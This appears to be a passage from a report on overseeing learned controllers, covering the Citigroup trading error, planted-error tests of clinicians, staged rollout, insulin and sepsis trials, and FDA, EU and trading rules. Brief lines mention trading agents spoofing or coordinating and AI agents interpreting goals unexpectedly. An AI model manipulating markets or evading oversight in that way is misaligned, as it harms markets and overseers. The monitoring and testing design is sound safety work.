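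Even if doctors on a real ward stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, some would still reach patients. If one recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe, about one patient in 330 would receive an unsafe dose over 18 decisions, which is about a sixth of the risk without doctors' approval. The same doctors would also stop about 290 of the 999 safe recommendations, so patients would lose part of the benefit if the adviser were better than doctors.

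### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

The trading case here is a human error that passed through ordinary software, with no reinforcement learning involved. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Citigroup's London-based broker a total of £61.6 million, and each set out the facts in a *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index, each worth $7,684, instead of the field for dollars. A data feed had failed, so the field the trader used as a check multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

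| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Sale the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by limits that the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which stopped individual orders and which the trader could not override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with a single click on "Override soft warnings". One of these concerned the total value of the sale, but because of the failed feed it showed only that the value could not be found. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

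The monitoring teams also failed to intervene in time. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it was busy calling other traders and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. It passed none of the alerts on. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale.

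The trader found the mistake after 11 minutes, on a separate screen that displayed the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the order took several attempts and about three more minutes. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

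Automatic controls had blocked or suspended about 94% of the sale by value, even though the person had approved it at every check. One more automatic control, a hard block on the total value of a basket, would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had none. Citigroup added a $4 billion limit there 11 days after the error. It also tightened a control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move. Staff had loosened that control from 5% to 15% early in the COVID pandemic and never reviewed it.

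### The dispute over a human in the loop

In 2026, financial officials began to say openly that human approval was a weak safeguard for fast AI systems. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international standard setter, considered overall accountability more important. In June, the board's draft guidance described real-time human monitoring of AI agents' decisions as impractical once firms use the agents widely. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called relying on a person to check every agent's action "unlikely to be realistic".

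An industry group convened by the Bank and the FCA had discussed similar problems in February. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members thought that AI could act too quickly for existing procedures to alert senior staff in time. Some also worried that using a kill switch on one system might stop payments that depend on it. Much of this debate concerns AI agents that plan and carry out general tasks, but it applies equally to a trading policy that acts every second.

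In October, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued final guidance calling for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses of AI agents and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

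That difference is a good reason to involve a person, who may notice an error that the controller's designers never imagined. People can also have information that the controller lacks. A doctor can see that a patient already has too much fluid, and an insulin user knows about an injection that the pump didn't record. Accountability alone is a weaker reason, because a firm can name someone as responsible for 1,800 decisions in half an hour even though that person can't check them.

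The officials doubt whether humans should approve every action, while the final guidance asks for approval of some. The Citigroup error supports both positions, because the trader's approval did not catch the mistake, but the trader stopped the selling after later looking at the risk screen.

### Designing the overseer's job

A person's approval is worth requiring when a mistake would be serious and there is time to think. This applies to every dose the sepsis adviser recommends, and to starting a trading agent's order, raising one of the agent's limits or restarting it after a halt. The FSB's draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value. At Citigroup, a second person independently entering the intended value of $58 million would have exposed the mistaken entry of $444 billion. Hard limits should still apply after approval, because both people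 could make the same mistake.

Doctors should choose a dose before they see the AI adviser's recommendation. The hospital can then measure how much the advice changes their choice, and doctors keep practising the decision. The simulation always used this order, so it can't show whether choosing first also makes doctors harder to mislead.

The screen should clearly show the consequences of a decision, such as the change from the present dose or the total value of an order. It should also show missing data as missing. A blank field might have made the Citigroup trader look again, whereas −58,000,000 was falsely reassuring. The evidence for adding more explanations is weaker.

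*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 US emergency and intensive care clinicians and interviews with 11. Of the respondents, 79% thought that overreliance on AI could harm patients. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred alerts that ask the clinician to opt in to a suggested change. These are opinions about mock alerts, and each comparison changed several features at once. Still, opting in has a clear safety advantage because a distracted clinician does not accept a dose by doing nothing.

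Designers also have to reduce the number of alarms by limiting false ones and combining those with the same cause. Citigroup's software could have replaced 711 warnings with one showing that the sale was 4,440 times the $100 million warning limit. Designers also have to rank alarms. In an earlier incident, in 2018, Citigroup staff worked through alerts in sequence because the software didn't rank them by value. They didn't notice a rejected sell order until after the closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million. If nobody answers a serious alarm, the software should suspend the order or switch to the fallback controller.

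Neither the simulated ward nor the 2023 experiment measured whether doctors lose skill when they rely on advice. Hospitals can guard against this loss with regular sessions in which doctors choose doses without the adviser, and trading firms can have staff complete simulated orders by hand. Traders should also practise stopping an order. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so the three and a half minutes between noticing the problem and cancelling the sale may have added about $350 million to the amount sold.

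### Testing the overseers

The FSB's draft recommends investigating people who always approve an agent's recommendations or override them very often. But a high approval rate is hard to interpret because it could mean that the controller is excellent or that nobody is paying attention. Planting unsafe recommendations and checking whether people reject them distinguishes between the two.

| Measurement | Figure from the cases above |
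|---|---|
| Planted unsafe recommendations that people stop | 83% in the simulated ward |
| Safe recommendations that people stop | 29% in the simulated ward |
| Change in the person's own dose after unsafe advice | 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute of vasopressor |
| Serious alarms that staff pass on | None of 284 at the Citigroup desk covering for absent staff |
| Time from noticing an error to stopping it | About three and a half minutes at Citigroup |
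| Quality of decisions without the controller | Not measured |

A hospital can measure how reliably doctors stop unsafe recommendations by planting some as tests, and it is safest to start in a simulator. To be 95% confident that doctors stop at least 95% of unsafe recommendations, the hospital needs them to stop all of 59 independent planted cases, because doctors with a 95% success rate would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of doing so. If the doctors miss one, the hospital needs 93 cases in total, with no other misses. The software must make it impossible for a planted dose to reach a patient and should tell the doctor about the test immediately afterwards.

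Staff should know that tests happen but not when. Knowing this could make them distrust good advice, so the hospital should check whether they begin to stop more safe recommendations. It should also plant doses that are only moderately wrong, because the 83% figure comes from extreme doses and a busy doctor is more likely to approve a plausible mistake.

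## Introducing the controller in stages

Simulator tests may miss problems that appear with real patients or in live markets. Developers can limit the resulting harm by giving the controller authority gradually. It starts in *silent running*, also called shadow mode, where it receives live data and the software records its recommendations without showing them to the people in charge. It then gives advice, later acts under supervision, and finally acts alone within narrow limits.

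| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Move on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Missing data, crashes, delays, wrong units, sudden doses | What the recommended actions would do | 300 patients or orders pass without a forbidden recommendation | A recommendation breaks a hard limit |
| Advice | How far people follow it and whether they catch its errors | How the controller would perform without their corrections | Staff stop all of 59 planted errors, and results are no worse than in a comparison group | Staff accept a dangerous recommendation |
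| Supervised action | How the controller copes with the states its own actions produce | Rare harms, and performance when nobody is watching | Results match predictions and every test of the fallback works | One serious harm occurs, or the fallback starts late |
| Limited autonomy | Slow drift, and harms too rare for a short trial | Patients, markets and order sizes outside the limits | Results hold for an agreed period, after which the team widens one limit | Harm exceeds the agreed rate, or monitoring fails |

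The thresholds are illustrative. The figure of 300 corresponds to a limit of 1 in 100, as in the earlier insulin requirements. A team should write down its thresholds before each stage, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. It should also return to silent running whenever it retrains the network, because the new weights define a new policy.

### What silent running can't test

Silent running exposes faults that don't show up in tests on old records. For example, a hospital archive may list a laboratory result at the time a nurse took the blood, although doctors received it two hours later. A policy tested on the archive could therefore use the result before it was actually available. In silent running, the policy receives live data, so it would be obvious that the result was missing.

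The main weakness of silent running is that people's decisions produce every state the controller sees. Suppose an insulin policy recommends 0.05 units more than the patient's existing pump delivers at each five-minute step. After two hours, the log shows 24 small differences. If the policy had been in control, they would have added up to 1.2 units, enough to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL at the earlier figure of 50 mg/dL per unit. Silent running can't show whether the policy would have cut back as active insulin built up, because the extra insulin never enters the patient's body.

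Once the doctor departs from the sepsis adviser's recommendation, the patient is no longer on the course that the policy's treatment would have produced. If the doctor and the adviser agree on 60% of decisions, independently each time, the first disagreement comes after two or three decisions on average, or roughly ten hours into a three-day stay. Every later recommendation is for a patient whose condition partly reflects the doctor's choices. These recommendations are still worth checking, since doctors will sometimes overrule the adviser in real use too. But they don't show how the patient would have fared under the policy's treatment alone, and retrospective estimates have the same limitation.

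### The AI Clinician's ward studies

Imperial College London has planned a sequence of this kind for the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning but not a deep network. According to Nagendran and colleagues, the system sorts patients into 750 groups.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a copy of the public registration for study NCT05287477, describes a two-step evaluation at two NHS hospital trusts in England. The software first runs silently on patients' electronic records so that researchers can compare its recommended doses with the doctors' doses. It then displays its recommendations so that researchers can assess whether doctors find them acceptable. The planned enrolment is 15 patients.

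A larger pilot, NCT05748301, would put the software on dedicated bedside computers in four intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* gives a planned enrolment of 64, including both doctors and patients. It also describes an earlier study, XP1, in which off-duty doctors saw batches of anonymised patient data and could judge the recommendations without affecting anyone's treatment.

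According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, the pilot will record system failures, response delays and how often the necessary data are available. Doctors will say whether each dose seems right, too high or too low, and whether it changes their prescription. They will also say whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. Their answers to this last question would show, before anyone builds an automatic version, how often doctors might stop it.

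Neither study appears to have published results by December 2026, and a registry still listed XP2 as not yet recruiting in May 2026. Even good results wouldn't show that the adviser saves lives, because XP2 tests feasibility and has no comparison group. The passive evaluation's registration reports 48,000 deaths a year among 250,000 UK sepsis patients and includes an estimate from past records that the algorithm could cut mortality by a tenth. At that death rate, a randomised trial would need about 6,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a cut.

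### Sixteen patients and a deep network

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a deep reinforcement learning policy that recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Researchers in Shanghai developed and tested it with the records of 12,981 patients. They trained one network to predict how a patient's glucose responds to insulin, then trained the policy on those predictions, penalising doses that differed from the doctors' own.

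| Step | Patients | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases from a hospital that supplied training data | 40 | Average difference from an expert panel's doses was 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate and 0.95 for senior |
| Past cases from another hospital | 45 | Experts preferred the network's plan to the treating doctor's in 64% of comparisons, and 66% when they repeated the review |
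| Live recommendations on a ward | 20 | Doctors would use 77.5% of the plans by their second review |
| Trial without a comparison group | 16 | Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL |

Doctors on the ward were more willing to adopt the network's plans at their second review, at least two weeks after the first. The paper describes both rounds as the same review, so the increase probably reflects growing trust rather than better doses. A hospital would need to plant errors in the network's plans to find out whether that trust was justified.

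The final trial ran from June to October 2022 and lasted up to five days for each patient. Doctors confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any of them. Between the first and last 24 hours, time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and time above 250 mg/dL fell from 10.6% to 0.9%. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, at 1.2% and 1.3%. No patient had severe low glucose, which the team defined as a reading below about 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help.

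These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the network did better than a doctor would have done. Patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control, and they ate standard hospital meals. To calculate the sample size, the team assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower average glucose by about 45 mg/dL, and in the trial it fell by 45 mg/dL. Doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten, so the trial tested the network and the doctors together, and some of those rejections may have prevented harm.

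The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare events. Sixteen patients for five days is at most 80 patient-days. If severe low glucose occurred on 1 day in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would be 92%. If the rate were ten times as high, the chance would still be 45%. A single event in such a short trial is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but seeing none is weak evidence for giving the controller more authority.

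### What a comparison group changes

*Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested iNCDSS, another insulin adviser from the same hospital, on 23 patients without a comparison group. iNCDSS calculates doses using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, rather than reinforcement learning. Typical glucose fell from 203 to 142 mg/dL, a larger drop than with RL-DITR. iNCDSS was later tested in a randomised trial.

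Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, then randomly assigned 149 patients at three hospitals to iNCDSS or to senior diabetes specialists. Time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the specialists (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points). The software met its target of being at most six points worse, but the trial didn't show that it was better. Good hospital treatment would probably have achieved much of the large fall in the earlier study anyway, and the same could be true of RL-DITR.

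Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations. The trial therefore came close to testing the algorithm alone, and it provides almost no evidence about whether doctors would catch a bad dose.

### Which recent trials used reinforcement learning

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, found by a search up to July 2026, and describes none of them as using reinforcement learning. It misses the trial in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), but that system doesn't use reinforcement learning either.

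Two of the seven trials put a neural network in charge of automatic insulin delivery, and in both the network had been trained to copy an existing model predictive controller. One trial compared the two controllers during 20-hour hotel stays, and time in range was 86.1% with the copy and 87.3% with the original. Both controllers also ran in the background on identical data, where their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Such close agreement is persuasive evidence for a copy, because the original has a known record. A policy meant to improve on the original has to give different doses, so it can't be tested this way.

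A University of Virginia team has registered a randomised crossover trial in type 1 diabetes that adds a component trained by reinforcement learning to an existing automatic controller, AIDANET (*Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva). The registration's summary doesn't specify whether the component uses a deep network. BiotechHunter lists 16 participants, who would spend 18 hours on each version of the controller in a hotel between February and July 2025.

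The design is a good example of staging. According to TrialX's listing, participants first use the existing controller at home for a week to establish a baseline. They then try the learned component under supervision in the hotel before using it at home for another week. AI Analytics' *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* lists a planned follow-on study with 50 participants, running from May 2026 to April 2027. Participation lasts about nine weeks, with most visits by telephone, according to UVA Health's notice.

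Work on vasopressors is less advanced. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when patients in septic shock should start vasopressin, a drug that doctors add when norepinephrine isn't enough. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a summary from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), reports that the study trained the policy on past records from 3,608 patients and validated it on past records from more than 10,800 others.

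Randomised trials are now testing fixed rules for the same decision. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes a 300-patient trial in which an alert prompts doctors to start vasopressin at a lower or higher dose of norepinephrine. The University of Aberdeen lists a trial called VASSPR that compares two thresholds across groups of patients. Either trial could show that starting earlier is better, but not that a learned policy picks the right moment for each patient. A randomised study of 18 patients with brain injuries has also tested automatic control of norepinephrine. *Personalized pulse wave propagation modeling to improve vasopressor dosing management* describes that controller without mentioning reinforcement learning.

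In anaesthesia, *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* presents a model that recommends fluids and vasopressors during surgery, but the paper is a modelling study, not a patient trial. For ventilation, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes a "Clinician Turing Test" before deployment, in which clinicians would try to tell a ventilator adviser's recommendations from those of doctors. The test could expose bizarre advice, but an adviser that copied doctors' mistakes would pass.

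| Study | Deep reinforcement learning? | Randomised? | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR | Yes | No | 16 |
| Virginia bolus component | Reinforcement learning, network not specified | Yes | 16 planned |
| AI Clinician, passive evaluation | Reinforcement learning, not deep | No | 15 planned |
| AI Clinician XP2 | Reinforcement learning, not deep | No | 64 planned, including doctors |
| iNCDSS | No | Yes | 149 |
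| Norepinephrine controller | Not described as such | Yes | 18 |
| Vasopressin timing | No | Yes | 300 planned |

RL-DITR is the only study in the table that clearly gave patients doses from a deep reinforcement learning policy, and it had no comparison group.

### From paper trading to live orders

RBC launched Aiden's two algorithms two years apart, which suggests that the bank introduced Aiden one task at a time. A firm also has to increase the size of the orders in stages. The figures below are calculations for the running example, not measurements from a live agent.

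*Paper trading* is the market's version of silent running. The agent receives live prices and chooses orders, but the software only calculates what would have happened to them. This tests data feeds, timing and limits, but not the market's response to the orders. The calculated trades are also partly guesses. If the agent offers to buy 1,000 shares at $50.00 behind other buyers' orders for 5,000, the software has to guess whether the agent's order would have been filled. Real orders of this kind tend to be filled just as the price is about to drop, so assuming too many would be filled makes the agent look better than it is.

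The firm can then send small live orders, perhaps 1,000 shares each, to reveal real fees, rejected orders and slow cancellations. Software outside the agent should enforce limits on order size, total position and daily loss, so that a fault in the agent can't remove them. If any position differs from the exchange's record, the firm should stop the agent and find out why before sending another order.

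### Why small orders say little about large ones

Under the square-root rule from the section on past records, if an order's effect on the price builds up as the order fills, the average extra cost per share is

c = ⅔ × σ × √(Q / V)

where σ is the typical daily price move, Q is the order size and V is the daily volume. The factor of ⅔ is there because the earlier shares cost less than the later ones. For the $50 share, σ is $1.50 and V is 100 million.

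| Order size | Extra cost per share | Extra cost of the order | Orders needed to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shares | 0.32 cents | $3 | 23,000 |
| 10,000 shares | 1 cent | $100 | 2,300 |
| 100,000 shares | 3.2 cents | $3,160 | 230 |

An order 100 times as large costs 1,000 times as much in total. The last column gives the number of independent orders needed before the extra cost is twice its standard error. It accounts for chance price movements, which change the average price by about 24 cents over a 30-minute order. At 100 small orders a day, the firm would need 230 trading days to measure a cost of $3 an order.

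Even a precise measurement of the cost of trading 1,000 shares would leave the cost of trading 100,000 uncertain, because the estimate for the larger order depends on the exponent in the formula. If the cost per share grew with order size to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5, the same small-order cost would imply 5 cents a share for the large order, or about $5,000 in total.

The agent and the market may also behave differently at the larger size. If sellers offer 2,000 shares at the best price, a 1,000-share order can fill at once, without testing how the agent spreads its purchases over time. Other traders have little reason to look for a pattern in such small orders. Raising the price by one cent would earn them at most $10 on a 1,000-share order, but up to $1,000 on a 100,000-share order.

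A firm should therefore increase the order size in steps, for example by tripling it, and predict the cost before each increase. Under the formula, each tripling should multiply the cost per share by about 1.7. If the measured cost is clearly higher than predicted, the firm should return to the previous size.

### Comparing the agent with an existing algorithm

The agent also needs a comparison group, which a firm can create by randomly assigning similar orders to the agent or to the firm's existing algorithm. If traders choose which orders the agent gets, they may give it the easy ones. Random assignment removes that bias, but the results will still be noisy. If the agent really saves half a cent a share, the firm needs about 18,000 orders for each algorithm before the saving is twice its standard error. Subtracting the price movement of similar shares could reduce the noise. If it halved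 the noise, about 4,600 orders for each algorithm would be enough.

Splitting each order between the two algorithms at the same moment would remove most of the noise, because both halves face the same price movements. However, each half would raise the price for the other. If the agent's buying attracts other traders, the existing algorithm pays more too, and the comparison hides the agent's fault. Assigning whole orders at random makes the comparison take longer, but more of each algorithm's effect on prices stays in its own results.

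Before moving from a pilot to all orders, the firm must check that every server runs the version it tested. At Knight Capital, a pilot that used only the seven updated servers could have run without error, because the fault was on the eighth server, which still ran old code.

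## What medical and financial regulators require

A company that wants to sell an insulin controller in the United States must first persuade the FDA that the device is safe and effective for a stated use. A trading firm needs a licence or registration, but its algorithms don't need individual licences. The firm must instead have controls that limit the damage a bad algorithm can do. The two approaches differ most when a developer retrains the network, because only the medical regulator authorised a particular version.

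### Closed-loop devices in the United States

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is the main US guidance on automatic treatment. It covers insulin delivery and systems that adjust fluids or vasopressors in response to blood pressure. It isn't binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to justify another approach.

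Much of the advice matches the engineering in earlier sections. The FDA suggests limiting each dose, how fast doses change, and the total given, including any drug "the body has not yet responded to". The limit on active insulin described earlier is an example of the last. Manufacturers should test the worst plausible combinations of patient, settings and faults. A fallback that relies on a person should allow for that person's reaction time. When automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that it accounts for manual injections.

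The FDA also warns that a controller that works well can mask a patient's decline. It may keep a worsening patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more vasopressor, so the low-pressure alarm never sounds. The device should therefore show past and present doses, with an alarm if necessary.

The guidance is much less detailed on learned controllers. The FDA wants a description of the network, its training and its data, but makes no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks developers to discuss their test plans with the agency. The guidance doesn't specify how many simulated patients are enough or how much a formal proof counts.

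Insulin controllers also have a binding rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, which the FDA wrote when it authorised Tandem's Control-IQ in 2019. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) puts these controllers in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and attaches "special controls" that every such product must meet:

- clinical data that represent the intended users and the situations they will face
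- a study showing that those users can operate the device safely
- evidence that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump loses contact, and when contact returns
- a stored record of commands, faults, alarms and lost connections
- a documented link from each hazard to a tested control
- a warning against use in children, unless evidence shows that it is safe for them

The FDA can also require the manufacturer to collect data after sale to look for rare harms. A trial of 100 people for 90 days covers 9,000 patient-days, so it has less than a 1% chance of including a harm that occurs once in a million patient-days. Ten thousand users would experience three or four such harms in a year.

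The manufacturer of a class II device usually applies through the 510(k) route, which requires it to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA received Insulet's application for a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm on 10 June 2025 and cleared it on 3 December (FDA, 2025). The manufacturer of a deep reinforcement learning controller can't use this route, and needs a fuller review, if the FDA decides that the network raises different questions of safety than existing algorithms do.

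The sepsis adviser is less clearly a medical device. US law excludes some software from that definition if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor can't tell from a deep network's weights why it recommended a dose, and has little time to investigate when a patient is in shock, so a developer shouldn't count on this exclusion.

### How a retrained dosing policy could reach patients

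A change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new application. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that AI developers include the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The version reissued in August 2025 keeps these three parts.

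Suppose a company sells a learned insulin controller for adults with type 1 diabetes, and few people in its training data exercised heavily. The company expects to collect more data from such people. A plan could work like this:

1. The company describes one change. It will retrain the same network at most once a year, with the same inputs and dose limits, to improve time in range for adults who exercise.
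2. It writes down how it will collect data, retrain, test and release. The test patients come from clinics that supplied no training data. To pass, the new network must gain at least 3 percentage points of time in range for people who exercise, lose no more than 2 for anyone else, and cause no more severe lows.
3. It assesses the risks of the change, including its effects on the pump, the shield and the fallback controller.
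4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the original device.
5. Once the device is on sale, the company retrains the network and compares it with both the original version and the latest one.
6. If the network passes, the company updates the instructions, tells users what has changed, releases the new version and monitors it. If the network fails and the company can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the result and keeps the old version.

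The pass marks are invented, but the FDA recommends each of these steps. The comparison with the original version prevents a slow decline. If the company compared each network only with the previous one and allowed it to be 2 points worse, the network could be 10 points worse than the original after five updates.

Step 5 is hard for a dosing policy because stored glucose readings reflect the old policy's doses. The company would have to rely on a simulator, an off-policy estimate or a new trial. In the FDA's closest example, software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer collects new clinical data and checks the retrained model against patient outcomes and adverse events. The example therefore doesn't support relying on simulations alone for a retrained insulin-dosing policy.

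If every update needed a trial, each trial could be large. Ying and colleagues' trial of a hospital insulin adviser had 149 patients and a confidence interval almost 11 points wide. If patients varied as much in a new trial, it would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the updated version was no more than 2 points worse than the old one, assuming the two were equally good. A trial in which each person used both versions would need fewer people, but even that could make monthly retraining impractical.

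### Changes that need a new application

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the reissued guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission. The table applies the 2024 text to the same insulin controller. Its answers are interpretations, since the FDA judges each device separately.

| Change | Could the plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more adults from the same population | Yes, if the new version passes the agreed tests |
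| Accept readings from a newer glucose sensor | Possibly, if the plan sets minimum specifications for the sensor |
| Add age as an input | Possibly, as a limited new input |
| Raise the maximum dose | Unlikely, because planned changes should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness |
| Treat children | Unlikely, because it changes whom the device is for |
| Replace the agreed trial with a simulation | No, because the company would be departing from its own method |

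A company can need a new submission even when retraining goes better than planned. In one FDA example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor and finds that it can now predict instability. The plan didn't include prediction or a way to test it, so the manufacturer can't advertise the new ability without another submission. In the ventilator example, a manufacturer makes the planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard, which also requires a new submission. Selling a version that departs from the plan would generally break US law, and the FDA can seize the product or seek a court order.

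The FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers set limits on the changes. It also allows for versions that differ between hospitals or patients. But if an insulin-dosing network retrained itself every night for each of 10,000 users, the company would have 10,000 new policies each morning and no clinical evidence about any of them.

A narrower form of learning fits the plan better. The company could freeze the network and let the software adjust only one number, such as its estimate of how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose, between 30 and 80 mg/dL. Engineers could then test or verify the controller over that whole range before sale. The controller would still adapt to each patient, and every dose would come from tested weights.

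### Europe's device law and the delayed AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest risk class. A notified body, which is an independent assessor authorised by a government, must examine the evidence before the system can be sold. The manufacturer must report on safety every year and get the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. The class of advisory software depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that advises on sepsis treatment would probably also be in class III, because a wrong dose can kill the patient.

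The AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including medical devices that need a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, recognise automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and resistance to faults, and lists backup plans as one way to provide that resistance. Developers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later learning. A dosing policy that retrains on records of its own doses would carry this risk.

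These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original 2 August deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. COBALT, a law firm, lists medical devices in the second group and explains that the technical standards and assessment systems weren't ready.

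The AI Act's requirements for medical devices could change again before 2028. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission can limit the Act's application where a product's own law already contains similar requirements. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the reforms' final adoption, describes a way to include human oversight and robustness in the existing device assessment, and a separate proposal from the Commission's health department to remove medical devices from the high-risk rules entirely. Whatever changes, a developer would be wise to build in an override and a fallback, since device law already requires manufacturers to control the risks they address.

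The AI Act has its own version of a change plan. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment. Device law applies separately, so the notified body may have to approve a retrained network even if the AI Act treats the change as planned. Systems already on the market when the Act's duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a major retraining might end that exemption.

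### Controls around a trading algorithm

SEC Rule 15c3-5, which the US regulator adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so through them. The broker must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would

- exceed a preset credit or capital limit
- have an unreasonable price or size
- appear to duplicate another order
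- break a rule that the broker must satisfy before sending it

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception for some customers that are brokers themselves. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The SEC imposed its first penalty under this rule on Knight Capital, which lacked the kind of automatic block the rule requires.

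The rule applies equally to a deep network and a ten-line script. If the running example's agent repeats a 1,000-share order every second, a check for duplicates or for total size over a short period should stop it. However, the rule doesn't require anyone to show that the agent makes good trades within its limits. FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, also requires staff who are mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm to register as securities traders.

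The EU's RTS 6, the detailed rules for algorithmic trading under its MiFID II law, goes further into development. It has applied since 2018 and covers the whole life of an algorithm:

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Test the algorithm away from the live market, including how it behaves under stress, and have a designated person authorise it |
| First use | Set limits on the instruments, orders, positions and trading venues involved |
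| While trading | Apply limits on price, order size and messages, and halt a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a person restarts it |
| Monitoring | Watch trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Emergency | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once |
| Every year | Assess and validate its systems, and stress-test them at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months |

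The firm's risk managers write the yearly validation report, internal auditors check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must tell its national regulator that it uses algorithmic trading, and the regulator can ask for details of its strategies, limits and tests. But the firm doesn't need the regulator's approval before using an algorithm.

Alerts issued within the time limit help only if someone acts on them, as the Citigroup error showed. After the resulting crash, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, made pre-trade controls a priority. In 2024, it began a review with national regulators of how firms set and use these controls.

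Limits on individual orders also do little against spoofing, since each order in Byrd's experiment could look ordinary by itself. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to run automated surveillance for signs of market manipulation. Coordination between two firms' agents is harder to find, because each firm sees only its own orders in full.

The AI Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses doesn't include trading algorithms. Its financial entries cover judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. The Act's duties on oversight and robustness therefore won't apply to an agent just because it trades, even after December 2027. MiFID II and RTS 6 remain the main EU rules for trading agents.

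### Looser guidance for banks' models

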